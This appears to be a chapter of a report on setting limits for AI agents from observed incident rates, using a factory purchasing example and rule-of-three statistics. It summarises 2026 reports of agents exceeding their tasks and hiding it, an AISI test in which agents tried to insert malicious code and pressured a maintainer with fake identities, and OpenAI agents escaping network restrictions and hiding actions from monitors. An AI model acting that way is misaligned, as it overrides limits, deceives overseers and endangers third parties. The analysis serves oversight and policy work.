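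### From a count to a limit

The factory could use this approach to decide whether its workshop agent needs approval for individual orders:

1. Choose the events to count. The factory counts an order as bad if the workshop has to return goods worth more than €500. It also counts near misses, such as an order that a supplier refused because it exceeded the agent's credential.
2. Record exposure as well as incidents. Exposure is how much the agent did. With two bad orders among 1,000 in March and three among 3,000 in June, the number of bad orders rose by half, but the rate fell by half.
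3. Fix the threshold and the response beforehand. If any block of 1,000 orders contains three bad ones, a person must approve every order above €500 until the factory has found and corrected the cause.
4. Name who decides. The finance director applies the rule, because the head of purchasing would have to do the extra approvals and might prefer to overlook a bad order. A deputy decides when the director is away.
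5. Review after each model change. When the deployer replaces the model, the count starts again at zero and the approval rule returns for the first 1,000 orders.

Fixing the threshold in advance matters because people can find an excuse for any bad order, for example, that the gloves were on sale or that the supplier's website was confusing.

A block can still reach or miss the threshold by chance. If the agent's true rate stays at one bad order in 1,000, about 8 per cent of blocks will contain three or more. If the rate rises to four in 1,000, 76 per cent of blocks will reach the threshold. Lowering the threshold to two would catch 91 per cent of the blocks with the higher rate, but would also restrict the agent in 26 per cent of the blocks where the rate had not changed. The factory can accept some unnecessary restrictions because each adds only a few hours of approvals.

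A regulator needs exposure data from many companies. Stein and colleagues suggest asking for the volume of use in each sector, the purposes for which people use AI and how often applications let it use tools. Companies may object that competitors could use these figures to find customers. Regulators could ask for totals instead, much as payment companies already give the UK's statistics office aggregated data.

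### What a million tool calls show

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) is probably the largest published study of agents in use. It analysed 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's programming interface. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a program or sending a message. Anthropic's model Claude classified each call. Only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of the calls, and 80 per cent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

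Even a small share can mean many irreversible actions. If the deployer with 200 million actions a day had the same share, its agents would take 1.6 million irreversible actions daily. The average also depends on what people use agents for. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can undo many changes. If none of those calls were irreversible, the share among the rest would be about 1.6 per cent.

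The figure for human involvement is an upper bound because Anthropic checked the classifications by hand and found that Claude had sometimes identified a person's involvement where there was none. Involvement fell from 87 per cent of calls for the simplest tasks to 67 per cent for complex ones.

Claude Code users changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. Anthropic infers that people move from approving single actions to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, though experienced users may simply give the agent harder tasks. Many interruptions also had little to do with safety. In 17 per cent, for example, the agent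 was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

On this basis, Anthropic advises governments to ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require approval of every action. The study is good evidence that users give up routine approval, but it can't show that doing so is safe, because it didn't count harmful actions. Anthropic also couldn't link separate calls into a complete run or tell whether a financial trade was real or simulated.

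### Forty-four incidents without a denominator

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR graded each case by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and what it did to conceal this. In 25 cases the agent did both, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection.

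Nobody can calculate a rate from the list, because it doesn't include the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. The list is also incomplete. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its tests to be cheating, but listed only those it considered most interesting. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from documents that Anthropic published with its models, so ranking developers by their number of entries would mainly punish Anthropic for disclosing more.

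No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs in any of the 44 cases, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all 44 if companies applied it. This is useful evidence about the incidents people have found, but an agent that successfully erased its traces would be much less likely to be among them. METR also can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

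METR gathered the cases for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information. They could withdraw without an announcement, so a company with something serious to hide could have left the study unnoticed. They could also remove non-public details that concerned them, and METR disclosed such removals only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

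The list helps most with the procedure's first step. A deployer that reads it will know to count cases where an agent exceeds its permissions or fakes a result, as well as ordinary mistakes. To calculate a rate, companies would have to record every such case and the number of runs, which is more than the systematic record of incidents that METR has asked them to keep.

### Ten runs out of 122

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a July 2026 test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge inside a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs (8 per cent), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet.

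AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of harm from any of the 19 actions. The actions started on 25 July, but security staff didn't notice unusual traffic until 28 July. The staff then stopped all the runs within an hour.

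The 8 per cent rate doesn't apply to ordinary runs, such as a purchasing agent looking for gloves, because they share none of the test's unusual conditions. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, to find out the most the models could do. In a number of runs, a faulty instruction also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its task.

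The rate also differed widely between models. Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions occurred in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21 per cent), one of 35 with Sol (3 per cent) and none of 44 with the other five models. Even these rates are doubtful, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so a single unusual run could lead to several more.

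The test still gave AISI a good reason to set a limit. AISI could conclude that its own test needed tighter controls without knowing how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a specific justification for internet access in each evaluation and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a run.

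### What a clean record can prove

Most companies will observe no severe event at all, and they may take this as proof that their agent is safe. A short calculation shows how much such a record is worth. If each action has the same probability p of causing a severe event, and the actions are independent, the chance of seeing none in n actions is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each action has probability p of causing a severe event, the chance of seeing none in n actions falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300,000 actions without a severe event, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000. If the rate were that high, we would expect about 100 severe events in 10 million further actions.

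| Actions without a severe event | Highest rate at 95% confidence | Severe events this rate would cause in 10 million actions |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower, but the clean record can't show that. Whether the company can accept the uncertainty depends on how much each event costs. A company can plan for a hundred wrong payments of $500 each, which add up to $50,000, but a hundred errors of $50 million each would cost $5 billion.

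The record also has to be long. At June's pace of 3,000 orders a month, the factory would need more than eight years to reach 300,000, and it will have replaced the agent's model many times by then. A large deployer could collect that many actions in minutes, but they would cover only those few minutes of the day.

The rule assumes that someone would have noticed every severe event. If people notice only half of them, the limit after 300,000 actions doubles to 1 in 50,000, or 200 events in 10 million actions.

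### Where the inference breaks down

Even a long record of observed behaviour is too short to show that catastrophes are rare enough. Suppose 20 waterworks let an agent adjust their chemical dosing for five years and nobody is poisoned. By the rule of three, after those 100 plant-years the true accident rate could still be as high as 3 per cent a year for each plant. If 1,000 waterworks then adopted the agent, up to 30 towns a year could suffer an accident. To bring the upper bound down to 1 in 10,000 a year, the operators would need 30,000 accident-free plant-years. If an accident did happen in that time, they would learn of the risk only after a town had been harmed.

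The operators could learn more from near misses, such as when the agent recommends a dangerous dose and a person rejects it. Near misses are more frequent than accidents and do no damage as long as the person stays in control. But they reveal only the kinds of error that people recognise, so an absence of near misses is not enough reason to let the agent operate the valves itself.

Actions are often not independent, either. If a fault appears only when a supplier changes its price format, 300,000 orders placed before the change contain no information about the fault. After the change, every agent using the same model might make the mistake on the same morning.

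A new model can completely invalidate the record of observed behaviour. OpenAI describes a model it designed to work for very long periods. During internal use in 2026, the model was supposed to share the results of an experiment only on the company's internal chat. After trying for about an hour, it found a way past its restrictions and posted the results on a public website. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle. Even a million runs with those models would have been misleading evidence about this one, because their lack of persistence had helped keep them within their restrictions.

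The data may also leave out the agents that matter most. As the earlier example showed, a regulator who observes only agents that identify themselves can underestimate the rate of harm about sixfold. Someone who runs an openly available model on their own computer may report nothing. Even a developer can miss actions by its own agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

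### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI used what it observed to withdraw agents' access and later to restore it. After pausing the long-running model, the company turned the model's failures into new tests and trained it to remember its instructions for longer. With these changes and the monitor that reviews whole runs in place, OpenAI gave a limited number of employees access again. On 20 July, it reported that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since then. It argued that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so companies should combine testing with limited, monitored use and be ready to pause that use.

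The failures support this argument, since the earlier tests had missed them. The evidence for restoring access is weaker, because several weeks is a short time and OpenAI didn't disclose the number of runs. The lesson also applied only where OpenAI was monitoring its agents. On the day it published the report, its staff were discovering that agents in a research test had broken into Hugging Face.

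That discovery led to a broader pause, in which OpenAI stopped research runs where its most advanced models could execute code. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned runs were still on hold on 18 August.

The next pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the automatic shutdown failed and that staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI's targets, published in August, allow one hour to notify staff and make a decision.

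OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the announcement came just after the company disclosed that its agents had acted beyond their instructions on US government websites. OpenAI said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested its defences further. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the company will not resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

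OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, but The Straits Times reports that it announced this only on 23 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the internet, and OpenAI made repairs before it resumed training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That conclusion doesn't rule out routes that take more effort to exploit.

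One restriction remained after the pause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that the most advanced models should be trained without live internet access, given the current state of monitoring and security. Observation had led OpenAI back to a hard cap, now with more layers of enforcement. The company also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers, and it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

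OpenAI stated in advance the conditions for ending the September pause, but it also judged whether it had met them. An internal safety group may review such decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A company under pressure to release its next model has an incentive to interpret an unclear test result favourably, so an outside reviewer with access to the evidence would make the decision more credible.

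### When people can no longer do without the agent

Another drawback of waiting for evidence before setting a limit is that people come to depend on the agent in the meantime, and that reliance can grow quickly. Chan and colleagues warn that human alternatives may become slower and more expensive, and that a user who stops an agent may fall behind competitors. A later Anthropic study, covering use up to April 2026, reports that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Many of them would probably resist losing it, though the figure doesn't prove that they couldn't work without it.

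In the factory, two of the three buyers might leave over the next two years because the agent does most of their work. If three bad orders then turn up in one block of 1,000, the finance director has to require approval of every order above €500. At 900 such orders a month and ten minutes each, the factory has to find 150 hours of staff time a month, roughly a full-time job. To avoid this, the director will be tempted to count one of the three bad orders as acceptable.

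A threshold agreed in advance makes this harder, especially if the factory can't change it alone. The factory's insurer could write the threshold into its policy, or a regulator could make it a condition of a licence. The people who set the threshold know little about the agent at the start, so they need a way to correct the threshold later. They could let the factory tighten it at any time, but loosen it only with the insurer's consent.

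Caps that expire can keep a business from depending on an agent before there is evidence of how well it performs. The factory might let the agent place at most half of its orders until 30 June, while its buyers place the rest. The cap would then lapse if a review of 6,000 orders had found no more than six bad ones. If the buyers' orders turned out better, they could take over the agent's half without hiring anyone. Making the cap's end depend on the review is important because a cap that simply ended on 30 June would reward the factory for skipping it.

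Once the cap is gone, the factory can make the agent's permission expire every year unless someone renews it based on recent records. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* similarly proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation to continue any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. OpenAI is still developing the rules and describes fully rigorous documentation as an aspiration.

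OpenAI's pauses mainly affected its own research and internal work, so they are weak evidence of whether it would switch off an agent that thousands of paying customers rely on. A threshold is more likely to hold if those customers can manage without the agent for a while. The factory could have its remaining buyer place 150 of the 3,000 monthly orders by hand, so that someone still knows how to order pumps without the agent. At ten minutes each, this would take 25 hours a month.
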